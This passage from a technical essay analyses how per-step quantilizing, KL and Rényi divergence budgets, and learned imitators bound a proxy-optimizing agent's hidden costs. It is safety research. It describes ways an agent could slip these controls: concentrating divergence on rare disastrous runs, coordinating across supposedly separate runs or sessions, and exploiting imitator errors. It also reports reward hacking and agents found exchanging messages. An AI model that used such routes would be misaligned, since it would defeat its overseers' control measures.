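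This way of choosing is wasteful when payoffs add up, because a good step can make up for a bad one, but it is ideal when nothing can make up for a bad step. In the earlier example where any mistake ruins the task, a base policy that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 0.6% of 100-step runs. An agent that can recognize mistakes and discards the worst 6.7% of its options removes them all and always succeeds. If the base policy gets only 90% of steps right, the agent still succeeds in 2.7% of runs, which is the ceiling for a factor of 1,000. The rule therefore suits work in which the main danger to performance is an occasional mistake that the agent can recognize, and it is a poor way to improve work that is already uniformly adequate.

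### Harms that involve only a few steps

The even split protects against harms that depend on all 100 actions at once. For simpler harms, it is much stricter than the designers asked for. If the total harm is a sum of separate harms, each caused by one action, the agent's expected harm is at most 1.07 times the base policy's, although the designers would have accepted 1,000 times.

Taylor asked in 2015 whether an agent could still quantilize each step independently under a weaker assumption than costs adding up over steps. One possibility, in the 100-step task, is to assume that each separate harm depends on at most k of the numbers and that the harms add up. The probability of any set of k numbers then rises by at most (1/qₜ)^k, so the designers can use the k-th root of q instead of the hundredth root. If pairs of actions cause the harms, k = 2, and the agent can keep just the best 3.2%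 of numbers at each step and gain 48.4. With k = 10, it keeps the best half and gains 24.9.

This assumption rules out the trading example, where the harm needs a million correct bits, but it is hard to defend unless the task's steps are independent. In most real work, an action changes the situation for all later actions, so a harm that appears to come from step 90 may depend on everything before it. If a designer chooses k = 10 and is wrong, the agent's worst-case factor is 10³⁰.

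### Fewer and larger choices

A designer can also reduce the number of selections. The agent can divide the 100-step task into ten blocks of ten steps, plan each block as a unit, and draw from the best half of the base policy's plans for that block. Ten selections at a ratio of about 2 again multiply to 1,000. The gain is about 7.3, more than twice that of the step-by-step rule, because a high number can now offset a low one within the same block.

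The agent only has to look ahead ten steps, and it needs few samples because it keeps half of its candidate plans. As with whole policies, it must follow each plan until the block ends or count any change of plan as another selection.

### When some steps matter more

An even split is the best schedule only if the steps are alike. Suppose the payoff at step t is wₜ times the number drawn, so wₜ measures the stakes. The agent gains wₜ(1 − qₜ)/2 at that step and uses ln(1/qₜ) of a total allowance of ln(1/q), which is 6.9 nats for a factor of 1,000. Selecting slightly more then adds wₜqₜ/2 per extra nat. If this return were higher at one step than at another, the agent could gain by moving some of its allowance there, so the best schedule makes wₜqₜ equal at all the steps where the agent selects. At those steps, the fraction kept, qₜ, is inversely proportional to the stakes. Where the stakes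 are too low to match that return, the agent imitates the base policy.

For example, if ten of the 100 steps count ten times as much as the others, splitting the allowance evenly gains 6.3 over a base of 95. The best schedule keeps the better half of the options at the ten important steps, applies no selection at the other 90, and gains 24.9. The allowance is so small that even if half of the steps matter only 15% more than the rest, the agent should use all of it on that half.

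Every schedule with the same product has the same cost bound, and the designers don't have to fix the schedule in advance. The agent can decide how much to select when it sees what is at stake, provided that the product stays below 1/q on every possible run. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) listed a related open question, which is when a quantilizing agent could adapt its threshold while interacting with its environment instead of using a preset one. Keeping a running total of the selection used so far answers the safety part of that question, since it shows how much selection remains. The agent still needs a way to decide whether to use the remainder now or save it for a more important step.

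### Accounting for best-of-n

If the agent uses best-of-n sampling on single actions, even best-of-2, the mildest version, can double the ratio at a step. Nine doublings give 512 and ten give 1,024, so the agent can use best-of-2 at only nine of the 100 steps. Each use raises the average payoff at that step from 1/2 to 2/3, for a total gain of 1.5.

At each step, the agent can instead use best-of-2 with a probability of about 7% and otherwise act as the base policy would, which keeps the ratio at each step to at most 1.07. But the gain falls to 1.2, because the ratio gets that high only for numbers near 1, while the bound assumes the maximum at every step. A quantilizer that keeps the best 93.3% has the same maximum ratio and gains almost three times as much.

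This accounting uses the largest ratio that could have occurred, but it is also valid to use the ratio of the action actually taken. Under best-of-2, a number x has a likelihood ratio of 2x. If the larger of the two draws is 0.9, the ratio is 1.8, and the agent uses up some of its allowance. If it is 0.3, the ratio is 0.6, and the agent gets some allowance back because that action was less likely under best-of-2 than under the base policy. As long as the agent uses best-of-2 only when it has enough allowance left for a full doubling, no run exceeds the factor of 1,000.

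With this change, the agent can use best-of-2 at about 33 steps on average instead of nine, and the gain rises from 1.5 to about 5.6. That is above the ceiling of 3.45 for quantilizers with a fixed fraction at each step. A quantilizer gets no refunds because every action it can take has the same ratio. The whole-run quantilizer makes the best possible use of the account in the 100-step task, with a gain of 9.7, but finding it requires knowing how likely each partial run is to end well. Refunds recover part of the difference without any planning.

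### Carrying unspent allowance forward

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule of this kind on a different problem: how to stop a language model from reproducing copyrighted books. It pairs a strong model that might have memorized such text with a weaker one trained only on openly licensed text, which serves as the base policy. At each token, the method stays as close to the strong model as it can within a limit on divergence from the weak one.

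Their total budget K covers up to T tokens, which gives a basic rate of k = K/T per token. At each token, the method may use k for every token so far, including the current one, minus what it has already used. In the 100-step task the rate would be 0.069 nats. An agent that used none of its budget in the first ten steps would have 0.76 nats available at the eleventh, enough to discard the worse half of its options. If every step is equally important, saving budget for later doesn't help, and the agent gains the same 3.3 as before.

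He and colleagues compared this rule with a constant limit per token and with a total budget that was all available from the start. Carrying the allowance forward gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than either. The upfront budget may have done badly because copying tends to start early in a passage, when the budget is still full. For the same reason, the method starts with a reduced budget if the prompt looks memorized. Among settings that removed at least three-quarters of the excess copying, the best one raised the share of supported claims in generated biographies from 9% for the weak model to 53%. The method ran only about 1.1 times slower than the strong model alone.

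Their main version limits KL divergence. A variant that limits the maximum ratio, as a quantilizer does, produced more fluent but less factually accurate text. The budgets were large by the standards of a cost guarantee. The tightest setting allowed 0.1 nats per token for 200 tokens, or 20 nats in total. Used as a limit on the maximum ratio, 20 nats would permit a factor of almost 500 million. A factor of 1,000 corresponds to 6.9 nats, or 0.035 nats per token over the same length, which is about a third of the smallest rate they tried. The experiments support this way of distributing a budget, but they don't show that a budget as small as 6.9 nats is enough to be useful.

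### A test on a simulated robot

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 weakens selection as tasks get longer to keep them safe. The closest match is *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025), which uses the same rule but doesn't mention quantilizers. Its method starts from a base policy with a tested failure rate and limits the likelihood ratio between the new policy and the base policy to α at each step. If the base policy breaks a safety requirement in at most a fraction ε of runs, the new policy breaks it in at most ε × α^T over T steps. Designers choose an acceptable failure rate and calculate α from it.

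In the test task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in time without entering a hazard. From about 10,000 runs, the researchers concluded with high confidence that the base policy failed at most 0.9% of the time. They then trained a faster policy under the limit. To keep the exponent small, they made each decision last ten times as long as the simulator's default and cut the maximum length of an episode from 100 steps to 21.

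Even so, the limit allowed little improvement. At α = 1.12, the guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate was already 10%, and the robot reached its goal only 2.1% sooner. At an α of about 1.25, the bound reached 100% and no longer ruled anything out. Keeping the bound at 10% over the original 100 steps would have required an α of about 1.024.

The measured failure rates were far lower than the guaranteed bound. From 1,000 test runs at each setting, Cloete and colleagues estimated a failure rate of at most about 2.5% over the range where the bound rose to 100%. For the policy trained under the limit, the estimate stayed that low even at α = 100, where the robot was 14% faster than the base policy. A second policy, trained without regard for the hazard and then forced within the same limit, was faster still but failed much more often. So at high values of α, safety depended mainly on what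 the policy had learned to do, which the bound doesn't take into account. That is reassuring about this robot, but a designer who relies on the training no longer has a guarantee against unknown harms.

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) applies a related idea to safety testing. Its framework searches for unsafe behaviour among an agent's sufficiently likely runs. The probability of any one run falls exponentially with its length, so the framework scales its likelihood threshold to length. It measures how safe an existing agent is but does not limit what the agent does.

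### Carrying a target forward

Aspiration-based designs take a different approach to the same difficulty. The researcher Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators developed them for agents that should reach a specified result rather than maximize a quantity. The agent receives a target for the total, called an *aspiration*, and passes it from step to step.

*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* describes the simplest version. Before acting, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from each situation and after each action. At each step, it gives every action its own target, which is the value closest to the current target that the action still allows. It then picks one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities set so that their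 targets average out to the current target. After seeing the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position between the new lowest and highest totals.

For example, a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average, and at the market it can buy three or six. If it walks, it will certainly get there, so its expected total will be between three and six. If it takes the bus, it has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes, so its expected total will be between two and four. The robot can meet its target by walking with probability 5/6 and buying three apples, and otherwise staying at home. It can also meet the target by taking the bus. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from two to four, so if the robot arrives in time, it aims for an average of 3.75, a quarter of the way from three to six. It gets nothing if it misses the market, so its overall average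 is two-thirds of 3.75, which is 2.5.

Under this algorithm, the expected total provably equals the target exactly, however many steps the task takes, provided that the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to several quantities at once, such as apples, oranges and money. The designers specify a set of acceptable combinations, and the agent keeps the expected totals within that set. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, so the agent avoids searching through whole policies, but it needs a model of every transition.

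None of this limits the likelihood ratio, because the algorithm has no base policy. Suppose an agent in the 100-step task, with numbers rounded to two decimals, has a target of 59.7, the average of the whole-run quantilizer. It can imitate the base policy for about 80 steps, but by then it has collected only about 40, so it has to choose 1.00 almost every time until the end. It meets its target, but its final steps are so improbable under the base policy that the worst-case cost factor exceeds 10³⁰. An agent that aimed a little above average throughout would meet the same target while departing much less from the base policy, but the theorem applies equally to both.

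The designers of these algorithms know that an agent can meet a modest target by extreme means. In their example, an agent that has to restore the average global temperature does so by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. They therefore have the agent favour safer actions among those that meet the target. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria, including staying close to a default policy learned from people and avoiding situations from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable. They also let the set of acceptable totals shrink as fewer steps remain, which gives the agent more choice among actions. These criteria influence the agent's choices but do not bound its expected cost.

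An aspiration can limit a harm only if the designers thought to include it among the tracked quantities. If one of these quantities records whether a certain event has happened, the designers can require the event's probability to stay below 1%. Dima and colleagues treat this as a special case of their method. For that event, the limit is stronger than a quantilizer's bound because it is absolute, while the quantilizer's bound is a multiple of the base policy's risk.

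## A fixed divergence budget for the whole episode

The rules so far limit the largest likelihood ratio that any run can have. Designers can instead limit an average by fixing a total KL divergence for the run and letting the agent use it wherever it helps most. This is easier to compute with and allows slightly more improvement, but it loses the guarantee against every possible cost.

### Adding up the steps

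The KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so it adds up over the steps of a run. This property is called the *chain rule*:

KL of the run = average of (KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T),

where KLₜ is the divergence between the agent's and the base policy's choices at step t, given everything that has happened so far.

Designers can therefore fix one total divergence and let the agent divide it among the steps. A natural total is ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, the divergence of a whole-run quantilizer with a cost factor of 1,000. In the earlier variant of the 100-step task, where ten steps count ten times as much as the others, the best agent with this budget uses almost 90% of it on those ten steps. It gains about 33, compared with 24.9 for the best schedule of step-by-step quantilizing.

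The agent uses its budget where each nat raises the proxy utility most, which may not be where the designers would want it used. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes language models that earn a reward when their answer to a problem agrees with the majority of their own attempts. The models are penalized at every token if they change their reasoning, but at only a few tokens if they change just the final answer. They can therefore earn the reward with the smallest penalty by leaving the reasoning alone and converging on one answer, whether or not it is right.

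The chain rule averages divergence over runs, so the agent can also exceed the budget on some runs if it stays under it on others. Suppose an observation appears in 1% of runs. The agent can imitate the base policy in all other runs and diverge by 690 nats when the observation appears, about as much as the unrepaired agent does over the whole 100-step task. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by defining the divergence for the worst possible sequence of observations. Their definition still averages over the agent's random choices, so an agent can imitate the base policy most of the time and depart from it drastically the rest of the time.

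### The best policy for a given budget

To find the policy that earns the most within a budget, it helps to replace the limit with a price. The agent maximizes its expected proxy utility minus β times its divergence, and the designers adjust β until the divergence equals the budget. Suppose the environment is not random, and let u(r) be the proxy utility of run r. The best policy produces each run with probability

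π*(r) = p(r) e^(u(r)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a short proof for choices among whole policies, and it carries over to runs. Substituting the formula for π* shows that any policy π achieves

expected utility − β KL(π‖p) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right side is largest when π equals π*.

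In a random environment, the agent can work backwards from the end of the task. Let Q(a) be the immediate payoff of action a plus the average value V of the situations it may lead to. At each step, the best policy is

π(a) = p(a) e^((Q(a) − V)/β), with V = β ln Σ p(a) e^(Q(a)/β).

The agent multiplies each action's base probability by an exponential of that action's future value. Chance events enter only through the ordinary average in Q, so bad luck does not force the agent to select harder, but did when the quantilizer chose one step at a time. In the earlier coin example, the bonus for heads raises the value of every option equally, so the agent selects equally hard after heads or tails.

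In the 100-step task, the payoffs add up and the steps are independent, so the solution is to tilt every draw by the same amount, with β at about 0.76. Numbers near 1 become about 1.8 times as likely as under the base policy, and numbers near 0 about half as likely. The average draw rises from 0.5 to 0.607, for a total gain of about 10.7. The whole-run quantilizer gains 9.7, and an agent that discards the worst 6.7% at each step gains only 3.3, although both have the same KL divergence.

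This agent also takes little compute to run. It can draw a number x from the base policy, accept it with probability e^((x − 1)/β), and draw again if it rejects x. This takes about 180 draws for the entire run, and the agent never has to simulate how the run will end. In tasks where actions have later effects, however, the agent needs an estimate of V, which can be as hard to obtain as the success probabilities a step-by-step quantilizer needs.

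### A budget and a constant penalty

Many training methods fix β, the penalty per nat of divergence, and let the total divergence vary. In the 100-step task, this gives the same result as a fixed budget if the designers choose β correctly, but the results differ when the task gets longer. Over 10,000 steps with β still at 0.76, the agent gains about 1,066 and its divergence reaches 691 nats. To keep the divergence within 6.9 nats, the designers would have to raise β to about 7.8, which would reduce the gain to about 107. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which models web-browsing agents as their environment changes, uses a constant penalty weight, with a separate reward and penalty at every stage.

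Total divergence from the base policy does not always grow with the length of the text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual objective for training on human preferences, in which a reward model scores the finished text once while the KL penalty applies to each token. Imitating the base policy incurs no penalty, so the best policy's total penalty never exceeds its gain in score over the base policy. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the best policy's total divergence cannot exceed 10 nats, however long the text.

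Averaging the penalty over the length of the text removes that protection. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model to work with catalytic materials, divides the sum of the log ratios by the number of tokens. With the same scores and β, the limit becomes 10 nats per token instead of 10 nats in total. The paper reports that its penalty controls drift in practice, but this kind of penalty sets no fixed limit on a run.

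Total divergence is also harder to measure on long runs, because the variance of a run's log ratio grows with the length of the run (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026, *To Reason or to Fabricate*). For the tilted agent in the 100-step task, the log ratio has a mean of 6.9 nats and a standard deviation of about 3.6, so an estimate of the mean from 1,000 runs would typically be off by about 0.1 nats.

### Rare events

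This spread matters for safety because the budget limits only the average log ratio, and individual runs can go far beyond the factor of 1,000. About half of the tilted agent's runs are more than 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy, and about 3% are more than a million times as likely. The most extreme run, with every number near 1, is about 3 × 10²⁵ times as likely.

Suppose the base policy causes a certain disaster with probability p. An agent that causes it with probability P must have a divergence of at least

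P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)).

If the base policy's probability of causing a disaster, p, is one in a million, a likelihood ratio bound of 1,000 limits the agent's probability, P, to 0.1%. A divergence budget of 6.9 nats allows P to reach about 55%. An agent could reach that limit by causing the disaster in 55% of its runs and, in the rest, behaving exactly as the base policy does when it avoids the disaster.

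A divergence budget gives little extra protection against rarer disasters. If the base probability is one in a trillion, the ratio bound limits the agent's probability to one in a billion, while a budget of 6.9 nats still allows 27%. The base probability enters the formula only through its logarithm, so making a disaster a million times rarer under the base policy only halves the probability the budget allows.

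Restoring the 0.1% limit for the one-in-a-million disaster would require cutting the budget to about 0.006 nats. The agent in the 100-step task would then gain only about 0.3.

These are worst cases, and an agent maximizing proxy utility within its budget has no reason to seek out a disaster that doesn't raise its score. The danger comes from harmful outcomes that are rare under the base policy but score extremely well, as when a program finds a flaw in its own scoring system. A ratio bound limits such outcomes even if no one foresees them.

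### Catastrophic Goodhart

When harm has an upper limit, a KL budget still gives a weak bound on expected cost. In the example above, if a disaster costs at most 1 and nothing else costs anything, the expected cost is at most 0.55. When harm has no upper limit, there may be no bound. The theorem behind this is from the 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues. They state it for rewards, but it applies equally to hidden costs.

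The result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean can be changed to raise its mean above any chosen value while keeping the new distribution's KL divergence from the original below any chosen positive limit.

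Their construction raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean. This requires a divergence of roughly (c/t) × ln(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the required divergence is about the same however high the threshold. With a heavier tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the required divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

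For example, suppose the probability of a cost above t is 1/t³ under the base policy. An agent that causes a cost above a million in one run out of 1,000 adds at least 1,000 to its expected cost, with a divergence of about 0.03 nats. If it instead causes a cost above a billion in one run out of a million, it still adds at least 1,000, but the divergence is only about 0.00005 nats. No positive divergence budget, however small, rules out an increase of this size. A whole-run quantilizer with q = 0.001 would still have at most 1,000 times the base policy's expected cost.

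A divergence budget limits expected cost much more tightly when the cost has a light tail under the base policy. For example, if that cost follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, no agent within 6.9 nats of the base policy can have an expected cost above about 10.2. But designers who rely on this need to know the tail of a cost they haven't identified.

To apply the result to agents, Kwa and colleagues assume that actions have predictable effects and that the total reward depends only on the final state. A language model meets these assumptions because each token extends the text and the reward model scores the finished version. They show how to turn the distorted distribution over texts into a policy that chooses one token at a time. This leads to what they call *catastrophic Goodhart*, in which the proxy reward rises without limit but the true value does not. It can happen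 with almost no divergence if the true value is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed. Measuring the divergence between the states visited instead of the actions does not prevent it.

The paper also identifies conditions under which a KL penalty works. If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. But the error and the true value may not be independent. Earlier experiments had found that true quality falls when a model optimizes a learned reward too far, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed. They suspect that the errors depend on quality, and that the features that fool a reward model also make the text worse.

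The theorem shows that the bad policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would need 13.35 nats of divergence to gain 0.026 points of reward, far less reward per nat than ordinary selection gives. The researchers propose a bounded or light-tailed reward as a safeguard, but this has its own problems. If designers clip a trading agent's rewards to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to increase gains or limit losses beyond that range.

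Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that picks at random among outcomes whose proxy utility exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. When errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the base policy's. The cost bound still holds, but the quantilizer may no longer be useful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly suggests that in at least some cases it is safer to optimize only up to a certain quantile.

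### Stricter divergences

The other members of the Rényi family lie between the average log ratio and the maximum ratio. The divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average squared likelihood ratio under the base policy. It equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*. Squaring gives large ratios more weight, even when they are rare.

A budget of ln(1,000) at order 2 means that the average squared ratio is at most 1,000. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products,

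agent's expected cost ≤ √(1,000 × base policy's average squared cost).

This bound holds for heavy-tailed costs as long as the average of their squares is finite. For the disaster with a base probability of one in a million, the bound is about 3.2%.

| Quantity limited to ln(1,000) | Gain in the 100-step task | Largest ratio of any run | Limit on a one-in-a-million disaster | Limit on a one-in-a-trillion disaster |
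|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the maximum ratio | 9.7 | 1,000 | 0.1% | One in a billion |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 9.9 | about 27,000 | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| KL divergence | 10.7 | about 3 × 10²⁵ | 55% | 27% |

The gains and largest ratios are for the agent that earns the most under each limit. Limiting KL instead of the maximum ratio adds only about 1.0 to the gain and removes nearly all the protection against rare disasters. In this task, the better reason to use KL is that the agent needs only 180 draws and no look-ahead.

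In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) respond directly to Kwa and colleagues. They prove that a budget of any order α above 1 limits how much the expected reward can rise, provided that the probability of extreme values falls at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. When θ is below 1, this condition allows some tails that are too heavy for a KL budget to limit the rise. It excludes power laws such as 1/t³, although the Cauchy–Schwarz bound covers that example.

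They also derive the best policy, which gives no weight to options whose reward is below a threshold and weights the others by their distance above it, raised to the power 1/(α − 1). At order α = 2, the weight increases linearly with reward above the threshold. As the order grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the remaining options approach equal weight and the policy approaches a quantilizer. At the other end of the family, KL gives the exponential weights derived above.

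In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising it to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the larger model's score rose and then collapsed. At orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when they trained a model to find nonsensical token sequences that a reward model overrated, so the result does not depend only on artificial tails.

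But Zhang and colleagues multiplied every divergence by the same β. A higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same β restrains the model more. Some of the added stability may come from stronger regularization in general. Comparing the divergences at equal reward or equal drift would better isolate the effect of the order.

Stricter divergences are also harder to budget. At order 2, the average squared ratio multiplies over independent steps, so the logarithms add. But when the agent's selection depends on earlier events, the simple average in the chain rule no longer gives the total. Designers can still keep the total within budget by adding the largest possible divergence at each step, but the agent then loses some of the freedom that made a single budget attractive.

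### Where an episode ends

An episode budget protects against harms that happen within one episode. If each run causes a separate harm, the expected harms add up, so a thousand runs with a ratio bound of 1,000 still cause at most 1,000 times the expected harm of a thousand base-policy runs. If a harm needs contributions from several runs, the ratios multiply just as they did for steps.

Suppose a disaster happens only if two runs each do something that the base policy does with a probability of one in a million. Two base-policy runs would cause it with a probability of one in a trillion. A ratio bound of 1,000 on each run lets that probability rise a millionfold, to at most one in a million. If each run instead has a divergence budget of 6.9 nats, two agents acting independently can raise the probability to 30%.

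If the agents can communicate, they can raise the probability to about 50%. One agent does its part half of the time, and the other uses its budget only when it learns that the first has acted. The ratio bound for the pair is a million whether or not they communicate, but an average budget lets them gain from coordinating. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had found a way to exchange messages, so designers can't assume that separate runs will stay separate.

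The same problem arises when an agent works in sessions and leaves notes for the next session. If the budget resets each session, the agent can spread a plan over as many sessions as it needs. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by treating the agent's whole lifetime as one episode.

A shared budget for everything the system does would restore the guarantee but greatly reduce how much each run could gain. If 100 runs of the 100-step task share 6.9 nats, each gains about 1.1 instead of 10.7. If they split a ratio bound of 1,000 equally, no run may exceed a ratio of about 1.07. With millions of copies, each would get almost none of the budget. Developers can keep separate budgets only if they have another reason to think the runs cannot combine to do harm.

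Training can also reset the budget. In the theoretical model in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), each round of reinforcement learning uses the previous round's policy as its new reference, with the same penalty, so the exponential weights multiply. Ten such rounds on the 100-step task, with β at 0.76, would bring the gain to about 42 and the divergence from the original base policy to about 158 nats, even though each round looked cautious on its own.

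### KL in current training recipes

Several influential published recipes have dropped the KL penalty that Cohen and colleagues described as standard in 2024.

*DAPO* (2025) modified GRPO, a widely used method that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DAPO's objective has no KL term. It clips each token's likelihood ratio, but that ratio compares the new policy with the one that generated the latest batch of answers, not with the original model. Clipping therefore keeps each update small but doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the original model over thousands of updates. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, lists removing the KL term among DAPO's improvements and does the same.

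Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), also from 2025, clips whole responses instead of tokens. It differs from the run-level limits above because, as *HISPO* (2026) explains, it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is the ratio for the whole T-token response raised to the power 1/T. If the clip allowed a mean ratio of 1.01, a response of 1,000 tokens could become about 21,000 times as likely in a single update. The normalization makes training steadier across different lengths by removing the growth with length that a safety budget is supposed to control.

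*Thinkquel* (2025) notes that developers can add a KL term to GSPO, but the method doesn't require one. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO at every stage of training an agent on a succession of long tasks, and reports that GSPO is more stable than clipping individual tokens. This is evidence that GSPO makes learning more stable, but it doesn't show how far the final agent has moved from a trusted policy.

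Papers that still use KL in 2026 report a trade-off. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that the KL penalty preserved a model's factual accuracy and its ability to judge its own confidence, but that training without it improved mathematics performance more. The paper criticizes the penalty for growing without limit as the reference model's probability approaches zero, which discourages new ways of reasoning. This unlimited growth is desirable for safety, and it is slow, since taking a one-in-a-million action with certainty adds only 13.8 nats to the divergence.

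Other results suggest that a mild KL penalty is too weak and a strong one too restrictive. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trains models to increase measures of their own certainty, and a KL penalty delayed the collapse of their responses but did not prevent it. *ARMOR* (2026) resets its reference model to the best model so far and finds that ordinary KL cannot provide both stability and improvement. A model can collapse onto a few shortcuts and incur only a small penalty if the reference model already used them sometimes. At a penalty coefficient of 1.0, training was stable only because the model could barely change.

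Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repair the reward instead. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, they argue that a sufficiently pessimistic reward model makes the KL term unnecessary. They start with a reward model trained on human preferences and lower the scores of responses selected by best-of-N sampling, relative to the scores of a reference policy's responses, while requiring the model to keep predicting the preferences well. Responses then keep high scores only where the data support them. On a summarization task, best-of-N with the new reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. An agent trained on the new rewards without any KL penalty also did well, even though it moved far from the data.

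These results show that a large divergence need not mean poor quality, but they don't replace a cost guarantee. The proof compares the method only with policies that the preference data cover, and preference data can't reveal harms that the people comparing summaries never see. The experiments also involve short texts with no environment to affect. The best-of-N version still has a likelihood ratio bound of N, while the version trained without KL has no bound.

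In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) consider tasks where the available base policy performs badly, so staying close to it would be of little use. People compare runs from the reward-maximizing agent with runs from a reference policy, and the method learns to correct the reward where it conflicts with their judgement. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The method uses the reference policy for comparison and doesn't limit how far the final agent may depart from it.

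## What a budget guarantees when the base policy is learned

The guarantees so far assume that the designers know the base policy's exact probabilities. Nobody knows these for human behaviour, so developers train a model (the *imitator*) to predict what people (the *demonstrator*) do, and use its predictions as the base policy. A budget therefore keeps the agent close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2024 that an agent can stay close to an imitator and still do things the demonstrator would never do, and that more training data reduces this problem very slowly.

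### Errors that training hardly penalizes

Developers usually train an imitator to maximize the probability it gives to recorded behaviour, which amounts to minimizing KL(demonstrator‖imitator). This objective penalizes the imitator heavily for missing something people do, but only lightly for adding something they never do.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator is then 0.01 nats. An agent that always takes the action diverges from the imitator by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is within a budget of 6.9. But its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the agent and the demonstrator can both be close to the imitator and still be infinitely far from each other.

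Maximum likelihood ratios do combine, because the agent's ratio to the demonstrator is its ratio to the imitator times the imitator's ratio to the demonstrator. If the imitator gives every run at most twice the demonstrator's probability, an agent with a factor of 1,000 relative to the imitator has a factor of at most 2,000 relative to the demonstrator. But ordinary training does not limit how far the imitator can overstate a probability. Suppose it gives harmful runs a probability of one in 10,000, although the demonstrator never produces them. Over 10,000 harmless demonstrations, this error lowers the imitator's total log-likelihood by only about one nat, which is too little to rule the error out. A whole-run quantilizer with a factor of 1,000 could then cause the harm in 10% of its runs.

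An imitator that acts on its own is much less of a concern. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how far such an imitator falls short of a deterministic expert. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, and the expert is one of M candidate policies, the expected shortfall after n demonstrations is of the order of R × ln(M)/n. The length of the task doesn't matter, provided that the same parameters govern every step. Earlier analyses had suggested that errors could grow with the square of the task's length.

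The learner never sees the reward in this result, so the result also applies to a hidden cost with an upper limit. But an agent with a ratio bound of 1,000 can multiply the imitator's excess cost by 1,000, and designers would need about 1,000 times as many demonstrations to compensate. The result also assumes that every episode restarts under the same conditions. Cohen and colleagues instead consider an agent that runs for a long time without restarting and keeps encountering new situations.

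### A rule with an exception

Their theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour. Each explanation is a program that predicts the next action, and a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The imitator raises the weights of programs that predict well, lowers the rest, and uses the weighted average of their predictions. This method, *Solomonoff induction*, is a standard formal model of open-minded reasoning with a preference for simplicity.

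The agent's opportunity arises when an *unprecedented event* occurs, meaning something that has never happened before and that a short program can recognize. One example in the paper is the first time the agent's next action would probably send an email to the White House.

To prove the theorem, we take any program in the imitator's collection and add an exception to it. Once the event happens, the new program searches for a policy whose expected proxy utility exceeds some value v, just below the maximum, and predicts that the demonstrator will follow that policy. If the exception adds Δ bits, the new program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Both programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data changes their relative weight.

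Every program in the collection has a counterpart with this exception. When the event happens, these counterparts together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all predict the same near-optimal policy. For every sequence of later actions,

imitator's probability ≥ 2^−Δ × near-optimal policy's probability.

The agent can therefore follow the near-optimal policy for the rest of its life at a total cost of at most Δ × ln 2 nats. (The published statement divides by the logarithm of 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser but still valid bound.)

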